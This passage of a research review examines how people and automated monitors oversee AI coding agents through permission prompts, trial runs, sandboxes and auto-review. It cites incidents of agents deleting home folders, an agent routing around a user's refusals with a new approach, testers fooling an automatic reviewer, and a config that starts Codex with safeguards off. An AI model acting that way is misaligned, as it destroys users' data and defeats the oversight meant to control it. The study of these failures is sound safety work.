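Staging can't undo some actions, such as a program reading a password, so YoloFS lets users set rules for files and folders. One rule makes YoloFS ask the user before a program opens a file. The prompt names the file and the operation, so the user doesn't have to work them out from a command.

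Staging can also reduce the number of prompts, since the user reviews the changes together at the end. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed an answer from the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, and succeeded about equally often either way. But Codex also averaged 0.4, by running commands in a sandbox and prompting the user only when a command had to run outside it.

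Zhong and colleagues also gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which an ordinary command had hidden destructive effects. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight of them. In the other three, it accepted the changes, which stayed staged for the user to review. In one of these, a deployment script copied the source folder and then deleted the original. The agent noted the deletion but assumed it was a normal part of deployment.

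A user might well make the same mistake. Zhong and colleagues can't say how often, because their tests used a script instead of people to answer the prompts.

### What users of trial runs reported

Horowitz and Heer watched people use trial runs. Each time the user saves a shell script, their system, ShellVis, runs it in a protected copy of the file system. Next to each line, ShellVis shows the output, the values of any variables that changed, and the files that the line created, changed or deleted. A permission prompt may not show the variables' values.

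The seven participants used ShellVis for four tasks. One task began with faulty code for deleting the folders of users named in a list. The list contained a blank line, which is dangerous in much the same way as the empty variable in the Steam script.

All seven rated both the line-by-line feedback and the protection of their files 5 out of 5 for helpfulness. Several had their own ways of testing risky commands, such as putting `echo` in front of a command so that the shell would print it instead of running it. ShellVis saved them that work. They also reported feeling safer, and one said they would "very confidently run the entire script."

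Given the Microsoft results, that confidence is weak evidence that people catch more mistakes. Horowitz and Heer did not count the mistakes participants caught or compare ShellVis with an ordinary editor. They also acknowledge that they probably recruited people sympathetic to the idea.

Participants noticed that when a script repeats an action for many files, ShellVis shows one repetition at a time, so users can miss an error in a repetition they never look at. The prototype's protection also did not cover network requests, and a script could still change real files if it gave their full paths.

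Wu and colleagues also did not test Caper's effects report on people. Diffs and staged changes can reveal harm that isn't apparent from a command's text, but none of these studies measured how often human reviewers would catch it.

A short list of changes will probably be easier to check than a long one. Most people would notice a deleted source folder in a list of three changes. Checking a diff of several hundred lines amounts to a code review, and every developer in Edmundson and colleagues' study of code review missed at least one problem.

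### When explanations make people check less

Overreliance means accepting what an AI produces even when it is wrong. Hossain and colleagues cite Bansal and colleagues (2021) and Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) for the conclusion that explanations can increase overreliance unless they make the AI's answer easier to verify.

A simple model of the decision to check shows why. Suppose checking takes k seconds, the reviewer believes that the action is harmful with probability q, and a harmful action would cost L seconds of work to repair. If a check would reveal the harm, checking is worthwhile when

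k < q × L

If the reviewer puts the risk at 1% and the repair would take half an hour, a check is worth up to 18 seconds. Reading a full log would take too long, but following a link to the one relevant line might not.

A fluent explanation can lower q, the reviewer's estimate of the risk, without lowering the real risk. The reviewer then checks less. A link to the evidence lowers k by making each check easier, so the reviewer can check more often.

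But people don't always use the links, and evidence they leave unopened can reassure them without helping them decide. In the second Microsoft study, some participants accepted a wrong answer because the display offered evidence for it, and some did not open all the screenshots.

Trials in code review show that extra material from an AI also takes up reviewers' time. In a randomized trial described in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), reviewers who saw changes that an AI had written in response to their comments spent 5.5% longer looking at the code, apparently because they felt responsible for checking those changes too. The increase disappeared when the team collapsed the changes so that reviewers saw them only if they chose to.

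The timing of help may matter too. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment that tested an AI assistant in two modes. When the assistant only answered questions, reviewers kept to their usual routine and examined all the code without relying on its first hints. A harness could similarly explain a command after the user has looked at it, instead of putting a reassuring description above it.

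Simply telling reviewers that an AI wrote the code may do little to improve their decisions. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), researchers tracked reviewers' eyes as they read Python files with planted faults and some passages labeled as AI-generated. Reviewers spent more time on the labeled code but did not scrutinize it differently.

These findings concern reviewers' time and habits and don't establish whether an AI summary helps people catch more faults. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) leaves it to future research to determine which kinds of evidence improve the review of AI-written changes.

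### Narrower permissions

The choices a prompt offers may matter as well as the information it shows. A user tired of prompts may choose "always allow" for a whole tool, which then permits later actions they would have refused. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, tested ConLeash, a system that offers narrower choices, such as allowing searches only within one project folder. ConLeash prompts the user again when the agent goes beyond what they have allowed.

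Sixteen people used both ConLeash and a conventional prompt. They granted lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and in 13.3% with the conventional prompt, and 15 of the 16 preferred ConLeash. ConLeash limited each lasting permission, so a mistaken one could do less damage.

But these results don't show whether people recognized harmful requests when ConLeash prompted them again. Setting their own rules did not make Yan's participants stricter when a prompt appeared.

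### Ranking the displays

This table ranks the displays by how strongly studies of people support them as a way to catch harmful actions or errors.

| Display | Results with people | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Linked consequences from a trusted monitor | 24.2% unsafe approvals, compared with 55.0% for a short description | Uncertain advantage over a full log |
| Full log with the user's instructions | 32.5% unsafe approvals | Slowest to read |
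| Exact arguments | 43.3% unsafe approvals | May be no better than a short description |
| Checklist linked to the agent's record | Faster, with the same number of errors caught | More confidence in missed errors |
| Trial run with a list of changes | Seven users found it helpful | No measure of errors caught |
| Summary of the agent's process | 39% of wrong answers identified with a flowchart | Can hide the step that failed |

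Trial runs rank low only because researchers haven't tested them properly with people. They may well belong near the top, since observed effects helped the models so much in Wu and colleagues' tests. An experiment could show several groups the same harmful and harmless commands, giving each group the text alone, a list of changes, or both, and compare their approval rates.

### Who should write the summary

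An agent should not be the only source of a summary of its own actions, because a mistake or hostile instruction that affects the actions can also affect the summary. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) found that 15 language models acting as approvers caught 98% of attacks when trusted software wrote the text they read, and 30% when the agent wrote it. The study did not test human approvers.

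In Hossain and colleagues' design, a separate monitor records the calls the agent actually makes, what they do, and where data comes from. If the agent reads several files and then writes a new one, the monitor treats the new file as derived from all of them, even if the agent copied only one. This lets the monitor connect report.csv to the raw invoice rows without asking the agent. The approach is deliberately cautious, so it can raise false alarms.

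Such a monitor can still be wrong. In a separate test with 120 violations, it detected 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It also raised five false alarms on 120 harmless actions. When its record of events was incomplete, it detected only 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps. That figure counts "unknown" verdicts as misses, although a reviewer who saw one would know that evidence was missing. The reviewer would get no warning only when the monitor judged a violation to be allowed.

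The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. When it blocked both violations and unknown cases, harmful runs fell from 52 to 6 of 120 with one agent and from 58 to 7 of 120 with another. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. Hossain and colleagues suggest leaving the clear cases to the monitor and sending the unknown ones to a person with a note of what evidence is missing.

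For shell commands, software can produce part of the summary without interpreting anything, by comparing the files before and after a trial run and listing the differences. A language model could then condense a long list into a sentence or two, but the reviewer would need links from each claim to the changes it describes.

Even with better links, a reviewer can misinterpret the evidence. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked models to find places where software no longer behaved as its documentation described. When the researchers organized the evidence for GPT-5.6 Sol, its score for locating the altered code rose from 0.46 to 0.67, but its score for understanding what had changed stayed at 0.60.

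Nobody yet knows how often people would notice an error in a summary from a source they trust. Hossain and colleagues think a necessary next step is to test this by showing reviewers some statements that are deliberately wrong or incomplete.

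## What users do with permission prompts in daily work

Companies that make coding agents can measure how users respond to permission prompts while working on real projects, with their own files at risk. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of prompts. In August, it put the figure at 97%.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Careful users would also approve nearly everything if agents rarely proposed anything harmful. If p is the share of prompts that are harmful, then

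approval rate = (1 − p) × legitimate approval rate + p × unsafe approval rate

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 prompts are harmful. These three imaginary reviewers all approve 97% of the prompts:

| Reviewer | Harmful refused (of 100) | Harmless refused (of 9,900) | Unsafe approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every harmful command | 100 | 200 | 0% |
| Catches about as many as Anthropic's testers did | 14 | 286 | 86% |
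| Refuses 3% of prompts at random | 3 | 297 | 97% |

We can't tell the best of these reviewers from the worst by the approval rate. More than 3% of prompts would have to be harmful for the rate to prove that users were approving harmful commands, and the share is probably much lower in ordinary use. Users also refuse harmless commands for reasons unrelated to safety, such as wanting the agent to try another approach.

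A reviewer can check every request and still approve almost all of them, as one at OpenAI does. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that decides in the user's place when Codex asks to act outside its sandbox. The model approved 99.1% of these requests in OpenAI's own work, but it refused 90.3% of the artificial test cases in which an agent went too far. The 99.1% may be slightly too high, because OpenAI measured it on requests that users had approved, which probably left out some of the worst.

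Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but thinks a 97% approval rate is high enough to suggest that many users approve by reflex. That may be true, but the approval rate alone doesn't show it.

### Prompts compared with plans

Claude Code can also present a plan for the user to approve before it starts work. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of plans, 13 times the rate at which they reject permission prompts. So these users are willing to say no to the agent and evidently read at least some of what it shows them.

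This makes it less likely that users approve prompts simply because they trust the agent in everything. But it doesn't prove that they neglect prompts, because a plan gives them more to object to. Suppose a plan contains n separate decisions and the user objects to each with a probability of 3%, the same as for a single command. If one objection is enough to reject the plan, then

P(reject the plan) = 1 − 0.97ⁿ

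For a plan with 16 decisions, this comes to about 39%. A user who gave every decision the same attention could therefore produce both of Anthropic's figures.

Rejecting a plan can also mean something different from rejecting a command, since the user is often just asking for a better draft. Little work is wasted because the agent hasn't started. By the time the agent proposes commands for an approved plan, the user has already dealt with the main disagreements.

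Interviews support this explanation. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) spoke to 17 developers in July and August 2025, most of them heavy users of coding agents. The developers put a lot of work into planning. They revised plans over several rounds, sometimes wrote the most important piece of code themselves, and split large jobs into small tasks they could test separately. One said that settling the design first was better than changing code later.

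They also put effort into checking the finished code, but they rarely watched the agent while it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was partly because small tasks finished quickly and were easy to check afterward. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers, so their habits may not be typical.

These developers cared most about the plan and the result, and permission prompts appear between the two. That focus makes sense for ordinary code, since a developer can reject a bad change after seeing it. It works less well for deletions and for data sent to other people, where a final review may come too late. Several of the developers also assumed the plan accurately described what the agent had done, which can hide a step that went wrong.

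### What developers say about reading prompts

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners about permission prompts. They interviewed 18 between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

| How respondents handle permission requests | Share of the 107 |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
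| Check the file they name | 31.8% |
| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because people could give more than one answer. Even among people who chose to answer a survey on this subject, only 25.2% said they focus on the command or title.

On another question, 75 people (70.1%) said they pay close attention to permissions. Only 51 said they read requests carefully, so at least 24 claimed close attention without claiming careful reading. Some of them may have been thinking of their settings, or of the few requests that worry them.

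Careful reading also seems to catch less than these answers imply. If 47.7% of Anthropic's testers had read every prompt carefully, those readers could have caught at most 29% of the dangerous commands they saw, because the testers as a whole caught only 13.6%. The testers and the survey respondents were different people in different situations, so this is only a rough check. It suggests either that people overestimate how carefully they read or that careful readers still miss many dangerous commands.

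In the survey, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another said that having to click something every 10 seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. A third interviewee read the requests before deciding and found it exhausting.

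Many respondents seem to save their attention for requests that look risky. About 77% said they check more carefully when the agent asks to write or delete something or to gain higher privileges, and 64% when a request is unexpected. Almost all were more willing to allow read-only actions. One interviewee described an agent that asked to delete the whole C drive, the main disk on most Windows computers. That person questions every deletion and prefers to do the justified ones by hand.

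Judging commands by how dangerous they look is a reasonable way to handle hundreds of prompts, and it should work when a command looks as dangerous as it is. It offers little protection against a command like `make clean && make`, which looks routine even when it does harm.

One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on with the task using a new approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether this approach stayed within the limits the refusals were meant to set. Salerno and colleagues therefore want tools to let users specify whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach.

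The survey has the usual weaknesses of self-reports. Its participants were also volunteers, recruited through professional contacts, Reddit and social media, so people with strong views on permissions may have been more likely to take part.

### Rules that stop the prompts

Users' settings are better evidence of what they do than their survey answers. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. It says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command that starts an interpreter such as Python, which runs other programs. Anthropic considers the two kinds of rule practically equivalent because a Python program can do almost anything a shell command can.

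It isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all users, nearly half had effectively switched off most of the protection that prompts give against shell commands. Otherwise, about a quarter of all users had.

Other users removed prompts in simpler ways. About 62% had used the mode that skips prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in that mode. Trębacz and colleagues found similar habits inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python." One configuration file always allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex with its safeguards off.

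These rules can permit actions that many people say they would refuse. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% said they were less likely to grant permission to delete files, and 23.4% said they would never grant it. But a rule that allows every Python command also allows a Python program that deletes files. The survey and the settings come from different groups of people, so we can't tell how many users are reluctant to allow deletion but have a rule that permits it. A user could easily allow it by accident, since the rule doesn't mention deletion.

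The spread of such rules should have lowered the approval rate, yet the rate rose from 93% to 97%. Each rule removes routine commands that the user would have approved anyway. People who skip all prompts also drop out of the count, which should lower the rate further. Agents may have made fewer bad proposals, users may have become less attentive, or newer users may have been less able to judge commands. Anthropic doesn't say which, or whether it counted prompts the same way both times.

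A harness that learns from its users' past approvals could make the problem worse. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a lasting preference, so a tool shouldn't treat it as permission to stop asking.

### Public reports of damaged and leaked files

Surveys and approval rates don't show what happens when review fails. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, in which coding agents misused files or could have done so. Most came from GitHub, where developers share code and report bugs. The others came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws.

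Of the reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing any damage. Among the reports of harm and attacks, 44% involved overwritten or otherwise altered files, 39% deletions and 17% leaked secrets. Users could not fully recover in 40% of the cases where the outcome was known.

Zhong and colleagues then looked for causes, and a report could have several. They attributed 168 reports at least partly to the model, 218 to the harness and 105 to the way users reviewed actions. Those 105 involved two different problems:

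- In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking.
- In 31 reports, the prompt did not tell the user enough to make an informed decision.

At least six reports must have involved both, since 80 and 31 add up to 111. The prompts in the second group included complicated one-line scripts, which are hard to interpret, and short commands that ran a script whose contents the prompt didn't show.

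A clearer display could have helped only with the second group, because nobody in the first was reading the commands. However, Zhong and colleagues conclude that frequent, uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything, so the two problems are connected.

### Readable commands that still caused damage

In some of these cases, the danger was plain in the command itself. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes Claude's explanation to a user after Claude Code had deleted most of the files on the user's Mac. The agent had run a deletion command that named three project folders and then `~/`, the shell's abbreviation for the user's home folder. Anyone who knew the abbreviation and read to the end of the line could have seen the mistake. But both the quoted explanation and the summary by Zhong and colleagues leave out whether the user saw a prompt.

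*Cursor AI Executes Destructive Command (‘rm -rf ~’) During Development Session*, a post on Cursor's forum, describes a similar command run by Cursor, another coding tool. The user had asked for help with a JavaScript project, and the agent ran a command to delete the home folder. The Mac's built-in protections blocked some deletions, but the user still lost personal files. The command was short and its target was visible, but according to the user, Cursor ran it without any warning or request for confirmation.

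Zhong and colleagues list a report of a user who repeatedly let Claude Code delete configuration files, approving the command each time without reading it. In another report, a user of Google's Gemini CLI clicked "allow always" while installing software, and the agent later deleted the documents, downloads and desktop files in the user's home folder.

Sometimes the prompt left out part of the command. In *Approval only showing start of command*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a Codex user noticed that prompts seemed too simple for what the agent was doing. The user tested this with two harmless chained commands. The prompt showed only the first, but both ran after the user approved it. An AI support agent replied that this was a known limitation and advised the user not to approve commands that weren't fully visible. Reading the prompt carefully would not have revealed the second command, because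 nothing indicated that part was missing.

Users may not remember what they approved. In *128 Gigs of data deleted in a flash*, a Cursor user describes asking the agent to find out why a program wouldn't compile. The agent said it had found the cause and asked whether to fix it, and the user agreed. It then deleted about 128 gigabytes of data. The user had approved a description of a fix and wasn't sure whether Cursor or a permission granted by mistake was to blame.

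Permission prompts sometimes work. One user asked GitHub Copilot to move a file, but it proposed deleting the entire folder. According to the summary by Zhong and colleagues, the prompt prevented the deletion.

### Why these reports can't give a rate

Measuring how often users approve unsafe commands requires counting the harmful commands they refused as well as those they approved. Public reports include some of the approvals and almost none of the refusals. A user who notices a bad command and refuses it has lost nothing and so has little reason to write about it, which makes the Copilot report unusual. A collection of public reports would contain mostly failures even if users caught nearly every harmful command.

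The reports also can't show how much riskier it is to work without prompts. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 290 reports (28%), and 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that skips prompts. The similar figures don't show that skipping prompts adds almost no risk, because the reports cover 13 products over two years and include weaknesses that hurt nobody, while the 25% describes one product in the middle of 2026. A valid comparison would need the number of harmful incidents per session with and without prompts, in the same product over the same period.

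After OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files, its employee Thibault Sottiaux said that this happened most often when users had given Codex full access, with neither a sandbox nor automatic review (quoted in Willison, 2026). His statement has the same limitation, because he didn't say how many people use Codex that way, so it can't be used to estimate the risk. He did explain that the model tried to set up a temporary folder by changing the variable that holds the location of the home folder, and then deleted the home folder by mistake.

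### Sandboxes and automatic reviewers

The makers of coding agents have responded mainly by having the agents ask for permission less often. One way is to run commands in a sandbox, which limits what they can access. In a common setup described by OpenAI, Codex works freely in the project folder and asks only before it edits files elsewhere or runs a command that needs the network.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have produced a prompt in manual mode, but an automatic reviewer handled them instead, approving 713 and refusing 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other 3, so the user was interrupted 3 times instead of 720.

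Sandboxes cause problems too, which appear in 41 of the 290 reports. Some blocked legitimate work, such as running a project's tests or using a graphics processor, and the harness then offered to run the command outside the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated offers like this push users to turn the sandbox off. Even with the sandbox on, the agent has to be able to change the project, so the sandbox can't stop it from deleting the project's files. Of the six harnesses Zhong and colleagues compared, Codex and Cursor used a sandbox by default. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot used one only if the user turned it on, and OpenCode had none.

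On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode, which reviews actions automatically, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans. Auto mode ignores a user's broadest allow-rules because those rules would let commands skip the review. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

A user in auto mode should see few prompts, and those that appear after repeated blocks deserve more attention than a prompt to run a routine `npm test`. People may still approve them too easily, as Yan's participants did when their assistant asked only when it was unsure.

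Automatic reviewers also make mistakes. In March, Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real actions that went further than the user wanted, and auto mode missed 17% of them. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 9% to 30%. Auto mode also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. These mistaken blocks matter less because the agent can usually find another way to continue.

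In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask an agent to clean up a pull request (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history, which the user never mentioned. Users have an advantage at this last step of vetting, deciding whether the user agreed to the action, because they know what they meant.

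For this reason, neither company presents automatic review as a full replacement for people. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is arguably a step backward for anyone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends manual review of high-stakes changes. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled OpenAI's automatic reviewer into approving commands, and don't expect such systems ever to offer firm guarantees.

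The advice to review important changes by hand is more realistic than asking people to review everything. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70.1% said they oversee an agent more closely when the work is important or risky. But the user has to know that a change is high-stakes before it happens, and in auto mode the harness may not show a prompt. To follow the advice, users need to switch to manual mode beforehand or set a rule that forces a prompt for particular commands.

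### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has also compared manual review with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model then scored each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity score of 7 out of 10 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a company's production database.

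Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. The rate was also lower in auto mode at every other severity level that Anthropic tested.

These figures describe flagged sessions, not all sessions. The share of all sessions that were flagged and contained serious harm is

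share flagged × share of flagged sessions with serious harm

If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, this share would be the same for both modes. Anthropic doesn't report how often the systems flagged either kind of session, or how many sessions it examined. The systems may also have missed some harmful sessions.

The two groups of users probably differed as well. Auto mode was not yet the default, so people had to choose it, and they may have kept it for safer work. Anthropic advised users to review changes to live systems by hand. If they did, manual sessions would contain more damage to live systems even if people reviewed commands as well as the model did. Session length could have the opposite effect, since auto mode lets an agent run for longer and so gives it more chances to do harm.

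Many users in manual mode also had broad allow-rules, which let commands run without a prompt. The 6.3% may therefore include harm from commands that nobody was asked to approve. The comparison is still useful for choosing a default because it reflects how people actually use manual mode, but it can't isolate how well people do when they see the exact command. To measure that, Anthropic would have to randomly assign users to the two modes and count harmful commands that triggered a prompt separately from those that didn't.

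## Why people run commands that strangers give them

People who copy a command from a web page and run it themselves always have the full text in front of them, while users of a coding agent never see some of the commands it runs. People run copied commands to install software, and criminals also persuade them to run ones that infect their computers.

### Installing software with one line

Some guides tell readers to install a program with a single command of this form:

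`curl example.com/install.sh | sh`

In a practice called curl-to-shell, `curl` downloads a script from a web address and `sh`, a shell, runs it at once. The user can see the address in the command but not the script's instructions, which go straight to the shell without appearing on the screen.

*PineAPPL* (2020), a paper about software for particle physics, uses such a command to install the programming language Rust. The paper explains that the command downloads a compiler, a package manager and some other tools. A user who came across the command in a permission prompt, without that explanation, would see only an address and a few options.

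The options protect the download. `--proto '=https'` lets `curl` use only encrypted connections, and `--tlsv1.2` rules out old versions of the encryption. `-f` makes `curl` give up if the server reports an error, so that the shell doesn't try to run an error page. These settings make it hard for anyone to alter the script on its way to the user, but they don't check whether the script is harmful.

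Reading the address also takes some knowledge. *NeoPDF* (2025), a paper about another physics tool, recommends a similar command as the "simplest way" to install part of the software. The address begins with the name of a GitHub server. GitHub hosts files for anyone with an account, and the name of the account that published the script comes later in the address. A reader who recognizes only GitHub doesn't know who wrote the script.

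Even a reader who knows the author can't tell from the command what it will do, because that depends on what the server sends when the command runs. By default, NeoPDF's script downloads the latest stable release, so the same command may install a different version next month. The user can fix the release by adding a version number, but the script itself can still change because the address points to the project's current copy.

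*HepLib* (2021) describes a method that makes review easier. The user downloads the script to a file with one command, makes the file runnable with a second and runs it with a third. The user can read the file before running it, and will see the same copy that will run. But the instructions don't suggest reading it. The script also installs other programs and libraries, so someone who did read it would have more code to check.

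All three papers describe physics software. They illustrate the practice but can't show how common it is or how many people open a script before running it.

### Trust in the publisher

Curl-to-shell is a defensible way to install software from developers whom the user has to trust anyway. Somebody who installs Rust will run a compiler that the Rust developers wrote. If those developers wanted to do harm, they could hide malicious code in the compiler, and reading the installation script would not reveal it. The usual alternative, a downloaded installer, is often a compiled program, which is harder to read than a script. NeoPDF's users can also build it from source, but the first step is another short command that downloads and compiles somebody else's tool.

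This defense works best against the fear that the publisher is malicious. It is weaker against mistakes. Valve had no wish to delete its customers' files, and the Steam script deleted them anyway. The defense also assumes that the script really comes from the publisher. The two risks add up:

P(harm) = P(wrong source) × P(harm from a wrong source) + P(right source) × P(harm from the right source)

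Checking the visible address reduces only the risk from a wrong address. Suppose that 1 address in 1,000 is wrong and always leads to harm, while a script from the right publisher does harm once in 10,000 installations. The total risk is then about 11 in 10,000, and a perfect check of the address would cut it to 1 in 10,000. With these invented numbers, it is sensible to check the address and run the script without reading it.

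With an agent, the user may not have chosen the publisher. Someone who follows Rust's installation guide has already decided to trust Rust. But when an agent needs a missing tool and proposes a curl-to-shell command, it has picked both the tool and the address, and the user may never have heard of either. The user then has only one line from which to decide whether to trust the publisher. A harness could make this easier by saving the script to a file, showing it to the user, and running that same file after approval.

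### ClickFix

In a fraud called ClickFix, a web page persuades visitors to paste a command into their own computer and run it. According to MITRE's *User Execution*, an entry in a widely used catalog of attack methods, the attackers present the command as a solution to some problem. The victims have no earlier reason to trust whoever wrote it.

ClickFix spread rapidly from November 2024. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2025) lists it as the most common way attackers first got into a system, based on notifications that Microsoft's Defender Experts service sent over the previous year. ClickFix accounted for 47% of these attacks and phishing for 35%. Stolen or guessed passwords, compromised websites and software flaws made up most of the rest.

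Microsoft's incident response team, however, traced only 28% of the breaches it investigated to phishing and social engineering combined. ClickFix is one form of social engineering, so its share of those breaches can't have been anywhere near 47%. Each of the two teams sees a different subset of attacks.

The ClickFix fraud was still spreading in 2026. In June, *ClickFix Now Cybercriminals' Favorite Malware Delivery Technique* (Palmer, 2026) reported that the security company ReliaQuest had ranked it as the leading way to deliver malware, with attacks on both Windows and Mac users. Microsoft (2026) says attackers heavily exploit people to get into systems, and lists ClickFix among the methods that still work.

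These victims had the complete command and ran it anyway, so making the text available isn't enough to stop people from running something harmful. It is less clear which step of vetting failed. Some victims probably never looked at the command. Others may have looked without understanding it, since most computer users don't know the shell. MITRE notes that attackers sometimes encode the command, which would prevent even an expert from understanding it by reading it.

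*"Prove you're human" just became the attack*, from the University of Texas at Austin's security office, offers an explanation that fits the first group: the fraud imitates a step so routine that almost nobody stops to question it. People who approve their hundredth `npm test` of the day are in a similar position. They respond to the kind of request they recognize and pay little attention to the exact text.

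Microsoft's advice against ClickFix relies little on users reading commands. Four of its five recommendations concern software, such as monitoring for a shell that starts soon after someone copies text. The fifth is to teach people that pasting commands from unknown sources is as risky as clicking suspicious links, which they can act on without understanding the command.

Operating systems can also intervene when someone pastes a command, and macOS now does so, according to ScamWatchHQ, an anonymous website about fraud. Such a check has an advantage over the web page's description of the command because it comes from software that the attacker didn't write. Its value will depend on how selective it is, since developers often paste harmless commands.

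### Why victim counts give no success rate

These figures, like the public reports of damage by coding agents, leave out the people who refused, so they can't show whether people usually run what a convincing page tells them to. For example, 1,000 people running a command is a success rate of 50% if 2,000 people saw the page and 0.1% if a million did.

Nor does ClickFix's lead over phishing show that it is more persuasive. Let N be the number of people who encounter an attack and s the share who fall for it, so that the number of victims is N × s. If Microsoft's percentages reflect the number of victims, then

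(N × s for ClickFix) / (N × s for phishing) = 47/35 ≈ 1.3

The published shares are consistent with either ClickFix or phishing succeeding more often per encounter. If ten times as many people encountered ClickFix as encountered phishing, phishing succeeded about seven times as often per encounter. If a tenth as many did, ClickFix succeeded about 13 times as often.

Counts of web pages are no better for this purpose. The Hacker News' *17,000 URLs Reveal How ClickFix Turns Trusted Websites Into Malware Traps* (2026) covers the security company CTM360's analysis of 17,000 addresses connected with the fraud. That number indicates the scale of the attackers' effort but not how many people they fooled, since a page that nobody visited counts as much as one that fooled thousands.

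To measure how often people run commands that strangers give them, researchers would have to show people a harmless imitation of an attack and count both those who ran the command and those who refused. Researchers have done this with phishing emails, and one test shows how much the choice of denominator matters. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) describes sending participants a fake phishing email, which included a security warning cue for about half of them. There were 46 clicks without the cue and 32 with it.

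| Clicks as a share of | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 18.9% (46 of 243) | 13.1% (32 of 245) |
| Those whose opening of the email the researchers could track | 26.1% (46 of 176) | 17.9% (32 of 179) |
| Those who opened the email | 48.9% (46 of 94) | 37.2% (32 of 86) |

The paper uses the last row because people who never opened the email could not have seen the cue. The same 46 clicks can mean that a fifth of people fell for the email or that half did, depending on who is counted. For permission prompts, the corresponding choice is whether to count all harmful commands or only those that produced a prompt.

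Among those who opened the email, the click rate was 11.7 percentage points lower with the cue. With groups this small, the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 26 points to a rise of about 3, so this test alone doesn't establish that the cue helped.

### How much the rate varies

Even with the right denominator, the rate at which people fall for a deception varies from one deception to another. *Phishing in an Academic Community* (2018) describes experiments in which researchers sent fake phishing emails to university students. In one, 419 of 450 students opened the email, and 349 of those (83%) clicked the link. Another email had a much lower click rate.

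| Students' field | Clicked in the second experiment | Clicked in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Arts, humanities and social sciences | 95% | 68% |
| Natural and mathematical sciences | 83% | 49% |
| Engineering and information technology | 74% | 22% |

The engineering and technology students clicked least both times. Technical knowledge may have protected them, although students in different fields differ in other ways too. Any protection was much weaker against the more successful email, which nearly three quarters of them clicked on. That was a larger share than that of the arts students who clicked on the less successful email. How convincing the email was apparently mattered at least as much as who received it.

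Microsoft cites a similar contrast. Phishing emails automated with AI had a click-through rate of 54%, compared with 12% for standard ones.

No single figure should be treated as the general rate at which people approve harmful commands. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of one set of dangerous commands, but they could have approved a very different share of a set that looked more alarming, or more like the rest of the agent's work.

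Phishing tests also don't directly measure how well people read a link's address, since a student who clicked may have misread it or never looked at it. To tell which, an experimenter would have to ask people where an address leads, much as one could ask them which files a `find` command will delete. Phishing rates probably don't apply to ClickFix, because a victim has to copy a command, open another program, paste and press Enter, which allows more time to reconsider than a single click.

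### Overseeing an agent on manipulative pages

When an agent uses the web for someone, a stranger's page influences the agent first, while the user watches. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied how well people protect themselves in this situation. Dark patterns are page designs that steer visitors toward choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked consent box for data sharing.

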